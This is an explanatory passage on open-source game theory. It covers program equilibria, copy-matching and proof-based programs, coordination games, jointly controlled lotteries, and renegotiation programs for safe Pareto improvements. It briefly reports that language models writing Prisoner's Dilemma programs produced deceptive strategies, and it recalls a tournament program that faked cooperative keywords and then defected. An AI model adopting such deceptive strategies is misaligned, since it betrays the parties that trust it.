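# Open-source game theory for bargaining, coordination and many-player games

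## What is an open-source game, and what does submitting a program change?

Open-source game theory is the study of strategic situations in which each player acts through a computer program that can read the other players' programs. The players choose their programs separately. Each program then receives the text of the others as input and returns an action, and the actions together determine each player's payoff. In an ordinary simultaneous-move game, a player can only guess how an opponent will decide. In an open-source game, a player's program can read the opponent's whole decision procedure, so its designer can include an instruction such as "cooperate if the other side is going to cooperate with you".

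The idea has several origins. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, took it from the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a player's entire program) written on their foreheads. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, was thinking of software agents that bid and trade online for their owners. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, were thinking of contracts, lawyers and shops that promise to match a competitor's price. The current name comes from Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, who apply the theory to both software and human institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws.

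### The base game

The base game is the ordinary game whose actions and payoffs the programs determine. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. With Howard's numbers the payoffs are these, Row's first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
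| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Column does, Row gets 1 more by defecting: 3 instead of 2 if Column cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. The same is true for Column, so both defect and each gets 1. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only combination of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own. Yet each player would get 2 if both cooperated. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off. Every outcome of this game except mutual defection is Pareto-efficient.

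A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold them if they respond as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1. Column can hold Row to 1 by defecting, and if Column cooperated even some of the time, Row could earn more than 1 on average by defecting. (Players may randomise over their actions, which game theorists call a mixed strategy; payoffs are then averages.)

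### The program game

In a program game, or open-source game, the players choose programs instead of actions. The designer is the person or institution that chooses and submits a program and receives the payoff. The program only follows its instructions, so there is no need to ask whether it is rational for the program to cooperate. Critch and colleagues therefore describe two games, one that the designers play and one that the programs play for them.

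Let *p* be the program of Row's designer and *q* that of Column's, and write *p*(*q*) for the action that *p* returns after reading *q*. Row's designer then receives *u*(*p*(*q*), *q*(*p*)), where *u* is Row's payoff in the base game. The pair (*p*, *q*) is a program equilibrium, in Tennenholtz's term, if no designer gains by replacing only their own program. For Row this means that for every alternative program *p′*,

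*u*(*p′*(*q*), *q*(*p′*)) ≤ *u*(*p*(*q*), *q*(*p*)),

and the matching condition must hold for Column. A program equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

The only difference from the base game is that *p′* appears twice on the left-hand side. The argument for defecting compares Row's two actions while holding Column's action fixed. When Row's designer switches programs, Column's program stays the same, but Column's action may change because *q* reads *p′* and can respond to it, so defection is no longer automatically the better choice.

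Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every Nash equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises is also a program equilibrium. Each designer submits a program that ignores its input and always plays the equilibrium action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the best reply to a program that always defects is to defect, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

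For the definition to work, every pair of programs has to produce a definite pair of actions. Kalai and colleagues give an example where this fails, in which two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each would have to be $50 below the other. They avoid this problem by letting a commitment depend on the text of the other commitment but not on the resulting price. Programs could also run forever, each waiting for the other. Tennenholtz rules this out with a simple programming language that has no loops, and Howard with a limit on running time.

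### The copy-matching program

The copy-matching program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Howard called it MIRROR. Just before his paper was printed, he learned that R. P. McAfee had established the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Tennenholtz later made the program the first example of a program equilibrium. According to *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), Howard wrote his version in BASIC, while McAfee gave a formula in the language of recursion theory, the mathematics of what programs can compute.

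Suppose Column's designer has submitted the copy-matching program. If Row's designer submits the same text, both programs cooperate and Row gets 2. If Row's designer submits any other text, Column's program defects, and Row gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Row's designer therefore can't gain by submitting a different program. By symmetry, the same holds for Column's designer, so two copy-matching programs form a program equilibrium in which both cooperate.

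No program can pass for a copy and still defect, because a program with the same text behaves in the same way. Howard compares this with the "green-beard effect" from evolutionary biology, in which a gene gives its carriers a conspicuous label and also makes them help others who bear the label. Mutants that carry the label without the helpfulness can exploit such a population. In Howard's model the label is the gene itself, so a mutant cannot keep the label and lose the helpfulness.

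Howard's program can check whether another program is an exact copy of it, even though a program that quoted its whole text would have to be longer than itself. It consists of a set of instructions, followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the other program begins with the quoted passage and then repeats it in quotation marks. Any program that passes must be an exact copy. In BASIC, the program takes 37 lines.

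Howard also calculated how the program would score in a mixed population of five programs that always defect and five copy-matching programs, with each program playing every other once. Each unconditional defector scores 9, because all nine of its opponents defect and it gets 1 from each game. Each copy-matching program scores 13, getting 2 from each of the four other copy-matching programs and 1 from each of the five defectors.

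### Two folk theorems

In game theory, a folk theorem describes all the payoffs that equilibria can sustain. The best-known folk theorems concern repeated games, where players deter one another from deviating by threatening to retaliate in later rounds. Tennenholtz proved a counterpart for games played once. A combination of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it in the base game with pure or independently randomised strategies and it gives every player at least their minmax payoff.

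The proof extends the copy-matching idea. For any target that satisfies the conditions, all designers submit the same text. It lists each player's part and, for every player who might deviate, the strategies the others use to hold that player to the minmax payoff. Each program compares the texts, plays its part if they all match, and otherwise punishes the player whose text differs. A designer cannot gain by deviating, because they would get at most the minmax payoff and the target gives them at least that much. Conversely, a designer in a two-player game never has to accept less than the minmax payoff, because a program that ignores its input and plays the safest mixed strategy guarantees it.

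Kalai and colleagues proved a stronger theorem for two players by letting the designers randomise instead of the programs. In Tennenholtz's model, a designer picks one program without randomising, and the program may return a mixed strategy, from which the computer draws an action. Kalai and colleagues let designers randomise over which program to submit, but their programs, which they call commitment devices, always return a definite action.

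In one of their games, two players each choose to fight or to relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. The best equal division is to toss a coin to decide who fights, which gives each player 5 on average. Players who randomise independently cannot reproduce this result, because sometimes both will fight and sometimes neither will. The best equal payoff they can get is 3⅛ on average, when each fights with probability ⅝. Kalai and colleagues report the same two payoffs for a more elaborate version of the game.

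Their devices toss the coin without a referee. Each designer includes a random number between 0 and 1, and the devices use the fractional part of the sum to select an outcome from the agreed lottery. If one designer draws uniformly, the fractional part is uniformly distributed whatever the other designer does, so neither can bias the result. If the two devices specify different lotteries, each plays a fallback action that its designer drew in advance from the strategy that holds the other player to the minmax payoff. No device in their model can react to the other's fallback action, because a device that could would escape the punishment. This construction makes a payoff pair an equilibrium payoff whenever the players could reach it by coordinating their randomisation and it gives each at least the minmax payoff. Each player can also still play the base game without committing.

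### Three ways to use another program's code

Both proofs rest on comparing program texts. The comparison is quick and always finishes, but it is brittle. Howard observed that inserting a few extra spaces produces a different type of program, and that the two types then defect against each other. A designer can add a list of other acceptable programs, but LaVictoire and colleagues point out that designers must still anticipate one another's work.

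A program can also simulate the other by running its code. If both programs simply do this, each simulation starts another and the process never ends. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise copies what the opponent does against it. Sooner or later one of the nested simulations cooperates outright, and the chain stops. Such a program can deal with opponents whose code is hard to interpret. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) proves that simulation cannot sustain every payoff that Tennenholtz's theorem allows unless the programs share random bits. Oesterheld's program also does not in general extend to three or more players.

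The remaining method is to prove statements about the other program. DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof, up to a length limit, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs cooperate if their limits are large enough. The wording of the code no longer matters, and LaVictoire and colleagues show that proof-based programs can cooperate even if their designers wrote them in different programming languages. But finding a proof can take a great deal of computation, and Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be impossible for an opaque opponent, such as a large neural network.

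Language models can now act as the designer. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models write Python programs that read the opponent's code before playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The resulting strategies included both cooperative and deceptive ones.

### What the folk theorems leave open

A folk theorem identifies the payoffs that designers could sustain if they had already settled on the right programs. Critch and colleagues doubt that the analysis should start there, because the outcome can be hard to predict even for two short, fully specified programs. They see little sense in modelling designers as in equilibrium when the designers cannot tell what their programs will do.

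Tennenholtz's theorem holds for any number of players, but a program equilibrium only guarantees that no designer can gain by changing their program alone, so two designers who change their programs together may both gain.

The theorems also assume that everyone knows everyone's payoffs. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, observe that earlier work on program equilibrium had neglected the losses that private information causes. Kalai and colleagues give one encouraging example. A treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and it takes two people to dig it up. Two players live at different places, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own. They cannot talk, and without commitments they can meet at the treasure at most two times in three. With commitments, each player chooses either a stubborn device, which always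 stays at home, or a flexible one, which goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn and to the third place if it is flexible. A player who has the treasure at home picks the stubborn device, and anyone else picks the flexible one. They then meet at the treasure every time, because each player's choice of device conveys what that player knows. But these two players want the same thing, so neither has any reason to mislead the other.

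Finally, there are far too many equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, both designers could submit a text that makes both programs cooperate, for 2 each. They could instead both submit one that makes Column always cooperate and Row cooperate with probability ⅗, for an average of 2.4 to Row and 1.2 to Column. Both are program equilibria, because a designer who deviates from either gets at most 1. Row's designer prefers the second text and Column's prefers the first. If each submits the one they prefer, the texts don't match, so both programs punish and each designer gets 1. Kalai and colleagues compare the designers to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a very large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both happen to sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the two succeeding without talking first.

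## How do programs that read each other coordinate?

A buyer and a seller who must sign the same contract without talking first have a coordination problem. Several outcomes would be stable if both parties expected them, but the two may expect different ones. Many base games have this structure. How much reading each other's code helps depends on whether the players agree about which outcome is best and whether they need to do the same thing or different things.

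### The stag hunt

Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose the payoffs are these, Row's first:

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both Nash equilibria. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player gains by abandoning the outcome that is better for both. But each may doubt that the other will hunt stag. If Column hunts stag with probability *p*, Row gets 3*p* on average by hunting stag and 2 for certain by hunting hare, so stag is the better choice only if *p* is above ⅔. Agreeing beforehand to hunt stag does not remove this doubt. As Critch and colleagues point out, a player has no reason to break such an agreement if the other keeps it, but still needs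 a reason to believe that the other will.

A program that reads the other's code can supply that reason. One version of DUPOC hunts hare unless it proves, within its length limit, that the other program will hunt stag. If its proof system proves only true statements, it never hunts stag alone, so its designer always gets at least 2. Two such programs hunt stag together if their limits are large enough. The argument from Löb's theorem is the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it depends on the code and not the payoffs. This version never earns less than a program that always hunts hare, and it sometimes earns 3.

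The copy-matching program, with hare as its fallback, gives the same guarantee but hunts stag with fewer partners. It hunts hare against a program that always hunts stag, so its designer gets 2 instead of 3 and the other designer gets nothing. DUPOC would easily prove that the other program hunts stag, and would then hunt stag too. Oesterheld's simulating program is slightly less safe than either because it hunts stag unconditionally with a small probability ε, so its designer gets 2ε less on average against a program that always hunts hare.

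The two designers do not even have to use the same method. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, studied four programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

- DUPOC;
- a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's;
- a more cautious relative of DUPOC that also requires a proof that the other program would probably defect against an unconditional defector;
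- the simulating program.

With suitable settings, every pair of these programs cooperates, but the copy-matching program cooperates with none of them. These results also depend only on the code, so the same pairs would hunt stag together if "cooperate" meant "hunt stag". Each pair would also be a program equilibrium, because both players would get 3, the highest payoff in the game, and neither could do better by switching programs.

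Two programs that always hunt hare are still a program equilibrium, by the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues on programs that ignore their input, so the bad outcome remains possible. A designer who switches to DUPOC alone gains nothing but also loses nothing, whereas a hunter in the base game who tries for the stag alone loses 2. Readable code therefore lets each designer attempt the good outcome without loss, but it cannot make both attempt it.

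### The battle of the sexes

In the stag hunt both players want the same outcome. In the game traditionally called the battle of the sexes, they want to meet but disagree about where. Two friends each choose between pub A and pub B:

| | Column goes to A | Column goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row goes to A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row goes to B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Meeting at A and meeting at B are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, both players randomise. If Row goes to A with probability *p*, Column gets *p* on average from going to A and 3(1 − *p*) from going to B. Column is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which requires *p* = ¾. By the same reasoning, Column goes to B with probability ¾. They then meet at A with probability 3⁄16, meet at B with probability 3⁄16, and miss each other with probability ⅝. Each gets 0.75 on average, which is less than the 1 that either would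 get by always giving in. If they could choose the pub by tossing a fair coin, they would always meet and each would get 2 on average.

Reading each other's code is not enough for the programs to settle on a pub. If each is instructed to "go wherever the other goes", meeting at either pub satisfies both instructions, and nothing selects one. A program could instead search for a proof that both will go to A and, if that fails, search for a proof that both will go to B. Critch and colleagues posed as an open problem the general task of building a program that tries for several outcomes in order. The second search has to depend on the failure of the first, and they did not see how to apply their version of Löb's theorem in that case.

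The programs can, however, build the coin toss. Both designers submit the same text except for a single bit, 0 or 1, which each picks by tossing a coin in private. Each program checks that the two texts match everywhere except at that bit. If they do, it combines the bits by exclusive-or, which gives 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ, and goes to A on 0 and to B on 1. If the texts differ anywhere else, the program goes to its own designer's favourite pub. (For this last step each program needs a label saying which player it acts for.)

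If Column's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is the result of the toss, whatever bit Row's designer writes. Neither designer can bias the toss, and each has an expected payoff of 2. If a designer submits some other text, the opponent's program goes to the opponent's favourite pub, so that designer gets at most 1. The arrangement is therefore an equilibrium in which the designers choose at random which text to submit.

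This works only because the designers submit simultaneously. If Row's designer could see Column's bit first, they would write the same bit, and the result would always be A. The bit must also be a fixed character in the text. Otherwise Row's designer could submit a program that reads and copies Column's bit. With this rule, Column's program would play B against such a program, because its text doesn't fit the template. A bit drawn only while a program runs wouldn't work either, because the other program couldn't read it.

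Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery. Kalai and colleagues credit the idea to Blum (1983) and to Aumann and Maschler (1995), and extend it from a fair coin to any lottery with their own method for combining two random numbers.

They also describe a version for people who sign contracts. Two parents dispute custody of a child. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets a payoff of 3 and the one who yields gets 2; otherwise both get 0. Each parent hands in a contract and a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2. The contract gives custody to the first parent if the numbers match and to the second if they don't. A parent who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability has an expected payoff of 2.5 whatever the other does.

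Instead of using envelopes, each parent can openly submit a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. The contract then depends on whether the two numbers have the same number of prime factors. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, only the parent who constructed a number can tell how many prime factors it has, and that parent can easily reveal them later. The contract would also need a clause for a parent who sees that they have lost the toss and refuses to reveal the factors.

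In the battle of the sexes, the programs only have to produce the coin toss. They don't have to enforce it, because once both friends know that the result is A, going to A is in each one's interest. If the programs can already read shared random bits, as in one of the settings that Cooper and colleagues study, they can use those bits and skip the construction.

### Dividing two jobs

Now suppose two players each choose between a job worth 3 and a job worth 1, and both get 0 if they choose the same one. The payoff table is that of the battle of the sexes with one player's actions renamed, so the equilibrium in which both randomise again gives 0.75 each. But the renaming matters a great deal for programs.

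Let *p* be any deterministic program whose only input is the text of the other program, with no label saying which player it acts for. If both designers submit *p*, both programs return *p*(*p*), so the players always clash and get 0. Neither reading the code nor sharing random bits prevents this, because both programs still receive the same input.

In the battle of the sexes, the same argument shows that two copies always coordinate, because they must go to the same pub. The results differ because of how the actions are named. If the friends' programs chose between "insist" and "yield", as in the custody dispute, two copies without player labels would always fail to coordinate there too.

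Programs that toss their own coins while running do only a little better. If each takes the better job with probability *r*, each player gets 4*r*(1 − *r*) on average, which is at most 1. Exclusive-or fails completely because its result doesn't depend on the order of the bits, so both programs would choose the same job.

The programs need a rule whose answer reverses when the two numbers change places. "The larger number wins" has this property, but then every designer would write the largest number allowed. Subtraction on a circle avoids that problem:

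1. The designers agree on an odd number *m*. Each draws a number from 0 to *m* − 1, all equally likely, and writes it into the common text.
2. Each program subtracts the other's number from its own, adding *m* if the result is negative. Call the result *d*. Unless the two numbers are equal, the other program gets *m* − *d*.
3. Since *m* is odd, *d* and *m* − *d* are different, and exactly one of them lies between 1 and (*m* − 1)/2. The program that has that result takes the better job, and the other takes the worse one.

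Suppose *m* = 5, Row's number is 1 and Column's is 4. Row's program computes 1 − 4 = −3 and adds 5 to get 2. Column's program computes 4 − 1 = 3. Results of 1 and 2 win, so Row gets the better job. With *m* = 3, the procedure is rock-paper-scissors.

If one designer draws a number fairly, every value of *d* is equally likely whatever number the other writes, so neither can bias the result. If the texts differ anywhere except in the number, each program takes the better job, and a designer who deviates from the common text gets at most 1.

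When the two numbers are equal, the complete texts are identical and the players must clash, by the proof above. This happens with probability 1/*m*, so each player's average payoff is 2(1 − 1/*m*), which is 1⅓ for *m* = 3 and about 1.98 for *m* = 101. No rule can do better with the same number of texts, because two designers who draw independently, with the same probabilities, from a list of *m* texts pick the same one with probability at least 1/*m*. An even *m* would add a second kind of clash, at *d* = *m*/2. With *m* = 2, the rule reduces to exclusive-or and always fails.

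### What the designers must already share

In these constructions, designers must choose matching program texts instead of matching actions. Both designers need the same programming language and template, and they must mean the same thing by each label. Kalai and colleagues state as a condition of their theorem that all players must know in advance which numbers stand for which outcomes.

Suppose Row's designer writes a coin-toss program in which 0 means pub A, and Column's designer writes one in which 0 means pub B. Both programs are fair, each would give both players 2 against a copy of itself, and neither designer has a reason to prefer one to the other. But the programs' texts don't match, so each program goes to its own designer's favourite pub and both players get 0.

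In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld said matching texts without talking is especially difficult for designers who write their programs at different times and for tasks more complicated than the Prisoner's Dilemma. He would like a program to still get a good outcome when it cooperates in a slightly different way from its partner, but said researchers have not settled which deviations a program should tolerate.

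Programs that use proofs or simulation can ignore the other program's wording in the Prisoner's Dilemma because there is a single good action to look for. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, by Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), the designers choose numerical parameters, so there is no wording to match. Neither approach is enough on its own for two players to settle on which pub to go to.

Simple signals are easy to agree on but also easy to fake. Oesterheld recalled an open-source Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, held around 2014, in which many programs checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. As he remembered it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

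Designers choose their programs before the programs read each other, so their choices may rest on wrong beliefs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two software assistants arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to Row and 1 to Column, the second 1 to Row and 3 to Column, and the third 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both get 0.

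Suppose each designer thinks the other will probably submit a program that demands its own favourite slot but gives way to any program that always insists on the opposite one. The best reply is a program that always insists. If both designers reason like this, one program insists on the first slot, the other insists on the second, and the meeting never takes place. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this miscoordination, because each program plays its part in a different good outcome. It is also a subjective equilibrium, because each program is the best choice given its designer's beliefs, even though those beliefs are wrong. Most earlier work on program games had studied their equilibria rather than the failure to reach one. The same temptation to insist appears in the game of Chicken. DiGiovanni and colleagues' remedy is to let programs renegotiate when their first choices clash.

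### Focal points

People often coordinate without talking by choosing an option that stands out, which Thomas Schelling called a focal point. In the battle of the sexes, the fair coin toss is a natural candidate because it is the only efficient arrangement that gives both players the same payoff.

In the forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, Demski argues that this kind of problem is typical. A Prisoner's Dilemma gains a cooperative equilibrium when players can read one another's source code, meet repeatedly, care about their reputations or can enforce contracts. No player can bring about this equilibrium alone, so the situation resembles a stag hunt. But there are usually many cooperative equilibria, which favour different players, and if the players try to enforce incompatible ones, they may all defect. This makes the problem a battle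 of the sexes, and Demski concludes that most collective action problems are bargaining problems.

One reader replied that four of the five examples they took from Wikipedia's article on the Prisoner's Dilemma fit Demski's account, including climate negotiations and the nuclear arms race. The exception was advertising by rival companies, which generally can't legally collude. The reader inferred that Demski was implicitly assuming that the players can communicate.

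Another reply compared what talking achieves in each game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it gives players little reason to trust each other, while in the stag hunt it should solve the problem. In the battle of the sexes, players can trust an agreement once they reach it, but they still have to choose which agreement to make.

A third reader objected that rational players defect in every round if they know how many rounds they will play. Vanessa Kosoy answered that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the number of rounds is finite but unknown. This dispute matters for Demski's argument from repetition, but not for the argument from source code, because programs that read each other can cooperate in a game played once.

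*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) makes clearer how much agreement a focal point requires. In its model, each player scores the possible equilibria by how much they stand out, and a focal point is an equilibrium with the highest score. To guarantee a single focal point, the players need the same scores, the same way of turning scores into choices and the same convention for breaking ties, such as preferring whatever is unique, central or extreme. In its experiments, language models often coordinated better than people but did badly when the task depended on numbers or cultural nuance. The job-assignment program also has a problem with numbers, because both designers must write the same odd *m* and no odd number is the obvious choice.

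Focal points are also less reliable when the players' interests differ. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) argue that even a minute asymmetry in payoffs may lead to large coordination failures. The asymmetry in the battle of the sexes is much larger, since one player gets three times as much as the other at either pub.

Someone other than the players could narrow the choice by deciding which programs are allowed. Kalai and colleagues suggest offering only commitments that lead to efficient outcomes, or to fair ones. In *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) proves that a commitment protocol can always be designed to achieve Pareto efficiency, whereas the folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues also allows inefficient equilibria. But efficiency does not determine who gets what, since meeting at A and meeting at B are both efficient. An equal split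 stands out in the battle of the sexes because the game is symmetric. Demski points out that real games are seldom so symmetric, which makes the fair outcome much less obvious.

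## What deals can programs reach when each side wants a different one?

When no split stands out, each designer has to guess what the other will demand, and a sensible guess can be wrong. The software assistants that missed their meeting were playing what DiGiovanni and colleagues call the Scheduling Game. Row's payoffs come first:

| | Column: slot 1 | Column: slot 2 | Column: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
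| **Row: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row's designer can choose to insist without being sure that Column will give way. Suppose the designer assigns probability *b* to Column's program being the demanding one, which gives up slot 2 only for the exact text "always slot 1", and the remaining probability to a program that always goes to slot 2. Submitting "always slot 1" then earns Row 3*b* on average. Any other text earns at most 1, because both of Column's programs would go to slot 2. Insisting is therefore the best choice whenever *b* is above ⅓.

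The belief itself is reasonable. A clever opponent might well choose a demanding program, because it exploits programs that give way and avoids a clash with those that insist.

If both designers hold this belief, the missed meeting is a subjective equilibrium. For Row's program *p* this means that for every alternative *p′*,

*E*[*u*(*p′*(*q*), *q*(*p′*))] ≤ *E*[*u*(*p*(*q*), *q*(*p*))],

where *E* is the average over all the programs *q* that Row's designer thinks Column might submit, weighted by how likely each one seems. A program equilibrium requires the inequality to hold for the program that Column really submits. Here it doesn't, since Row would get 1 by going to slot 2.

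Almost any program belongs to some subjective equilibrium if beliefs are strange enough, so finding a good program in one would prove little. DiGiovanni and colleagues instead look for a change to a program that its designer would accept under a wide range of beliefs.

### Improving a game without predicting it

The kind of change they use comes from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022). In that paper's main example, two countries both want a desert that turns out to contain oil. Each country leaves the decision to a representative, who can demand the desert or give it up, with or without an army. Having an army is better whatever the other side does, so both representatives will arm. If both also demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

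Neither parliament knows how likely war is, so neither can tell whether a particular division of the desert would be better for it than leaving the decision to the representatives. Both can still do better if each tells its representative to leave the army at home and to treat incompatible unarmed demands as if they were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same strategic problem as before, with unarmed demands in place of armed ones. They divide the desert as they would have if they had reached a peaceful division with armies, and where they would have gone to war, they make incompatible demands without anyone dying. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the matching one, since otherwise a country could gain by sending its army. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that such conditional instructions can form a program equilibrium.

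A safe Pareto improvement is a change of this kind, which never leaves any player worse off than the original arrangement would have. The argument doesn't use probabilities, but it makes two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does. Second, they play two games the same way if the games are isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs. Under these assumptions, finding a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, so no known fast method works in every case. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an outsider who decides which game other people will play.

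Instructions that improve on the original ones may still be worse than a third set. For example, a country might prefer to give its representative tougher orders than either the original ones or the safe ones. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, credits Oesterheld with pointing out this problem. To solve it, the improvement has to work for whatever program a designer was going to submit, and the designer has to want it.

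### A program that renegotiates

DiGiovanni and colleagues build such an improvement by wrapping one program inside another. Row's designer starts with the program they would otherwise have submitted, which becomes the default program. They add a renegotiation function, which assigns to each outcome a replacement that is at least as good for both players, and in some cases better for at least one. Row's finished program then works like this:

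1. It checks whether Column's program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its own default program against Column's program and returns the resulting action.
2. If Column's program does renegotiate, Row's program works out what the two default programs would do against each other. This is the default outcome.
3. It looks up the default outcome in both renegotiation functions.
4. If both functions give the same replacement, it plays Row's part of that replacement.
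5. If they give different replacements, it plays Row's part of the default outcome.

Suppose both default programs always insist, and both renegotiation functions replace any clash with slot 3. The programs compute that their defaults would clash and that the replacements match, so they meet at slot 3 for a payoff of 1 each. If the defaults would have met anyway, the outcome stays the same. Adding these renegotiation functions to both programs is therefore a safe Pareto improvement, whatever the defaults are.

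A designer might still refuse to wrap their program for fear of looking soft. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out with an assumption about beliefs, that renegotiation won't be punished. It has two parts, both about pairs of programs that fail to renegotiate with each other:

- Row's designer is certain that Column's program will treat Row's renegotiation program exactly as it would have treated Row's default program.
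- Any default program that a designer would actually choose treats the other side's renegotiation program as it would treat that program's default.

Given this assumption, Row's designer never loses by wrapping. If Column's program doesn't renegotiate, it treats Row's program as before, so Row's payoff is unchanged. If Column's program renegotiates but proposes a different replacement, both programs fall back on their defaults, so Row's payoff is again unchanged. If the replacements match, Row does at least as well as before. DiGiovanni and colleagues add that a designer who expects the same payoff either way will choose to renegotiate, since it creates more chances to coordinate.

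The assumption also excludes some programs that are not spiteful, such as Column's demanding program, which gives way only to the exact text "always slot 1". If Row's designer put that text inside a renegotiation program, the whole program would no longer match, so the demanding program would go to slot 2 and Row would get 0 instead of 3. The beliefs that caused the missed meeting therefore give Row's designer a reason not to renegotiate. The argument works only if the designer expects a demanding program to look inside the renegotiation program and give way to the stubborn program it finds there.

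### Which improvement?

Slot 3 is only one possible replacement for a clash. Row's renegotiation function could replace the clash with slot 1 and Column's could replace it with slot 2. Both slots improve on 0, but they don't match, so the programs still clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already noticed this difficulty, which they call the selection problem. For example, two countries might both prefer a lottery to a war but disagree about the odds, because the stronger one wants odds that match its chance of winning the war and the weaker one wants a fair coin toss.

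DiGiovanni and colleagues deal with part of the problem by letting each program name a set of replacements it would accept. If the sets overlap, a selection function must pick an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on. If they don't overlap, the default outcome stands. The programs can also use shared randomness to agree on lotteries, so the payoffs can be averages of those in the table.

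Suppose Row's program accepts slot 1 and every outcome that is no better than slot 1 for either player, which means every outcome that gives Column at most 1. Column's program likewise accepts every outcome that gives Row at most 1. The best outcome that both programs accept gives each player 1, so they settle on slot 3. If Column's program also accepts slot 1, Row gets 3 instead. Accepting a large set of outcomes lets Row's designer try for slot 1 and still be able to get something if Column's program refuses it.

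Both programs need the same selection function. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that a designer who dislikes a selection function can compensate by changing the set. In the extreme case, both programs name only the outcome that some other function would have picked, so every selection function picks it. Neither designer therefore has a reason to hold out for a particular function, but they still have to agree on one beforehand, as they would on a programming language or the labels for the two pubs.

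Another drawback of fixed sets is that accepting one more outcome can lower a player's payoff. Suppose Row's program makes a harsh demand, a lottery that gives slot 1 with probability 80% and a clash otherwise. The lottery is worth 2.4 to Row and 0.8 to Column. If Column's program accepts only slot 3, adding slot 3 to Row's set raises Row's payoff from 0 to 1. But if Column's program accepts both slot 3 and the lottery, adding slot 3 might lower Row's payoff from 2.4 to 1, because neither outcome is better for both players and the selection function may pick either.

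The solution is to let the set depend on the other program. Row's program reads the rule Column's program uses to choose its set, and adds slot 3 only when there would otherwise be no agreement. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this conditional set-valued renegotiation. Since each program's set can depend on the other's rule, the two could in principle wait for each other forever, but the model assumes that every pair of programs finishes.

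### The Pareto meet minimum

These programs can guarantee each player at least their Pareto meet minimum, the worst payoff they receive in any Pareto-efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and the lotteries between them. These give each player between 1 and 3, so the Pareto meet minimum is 1 for each. The name comes from the economist Matthew Rabin, who proved that players who talk before a game get at least this much if they know each other's strategies. He also showed that his guarantee fails if they may be mistaken about those strategies, which is the case that matters here.

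To get it back, each program adds a carefully chosen group of outcomes to its set. Row's program first works out the outcome that the two programs would reach without any addition. It then adds every outcome that meets two conditions:

- Column gets exactly the larger of two amounts: what it would have had anyway and its Pareto meet minimum.
- Row gets at least the larger of the same two amounts for Row.

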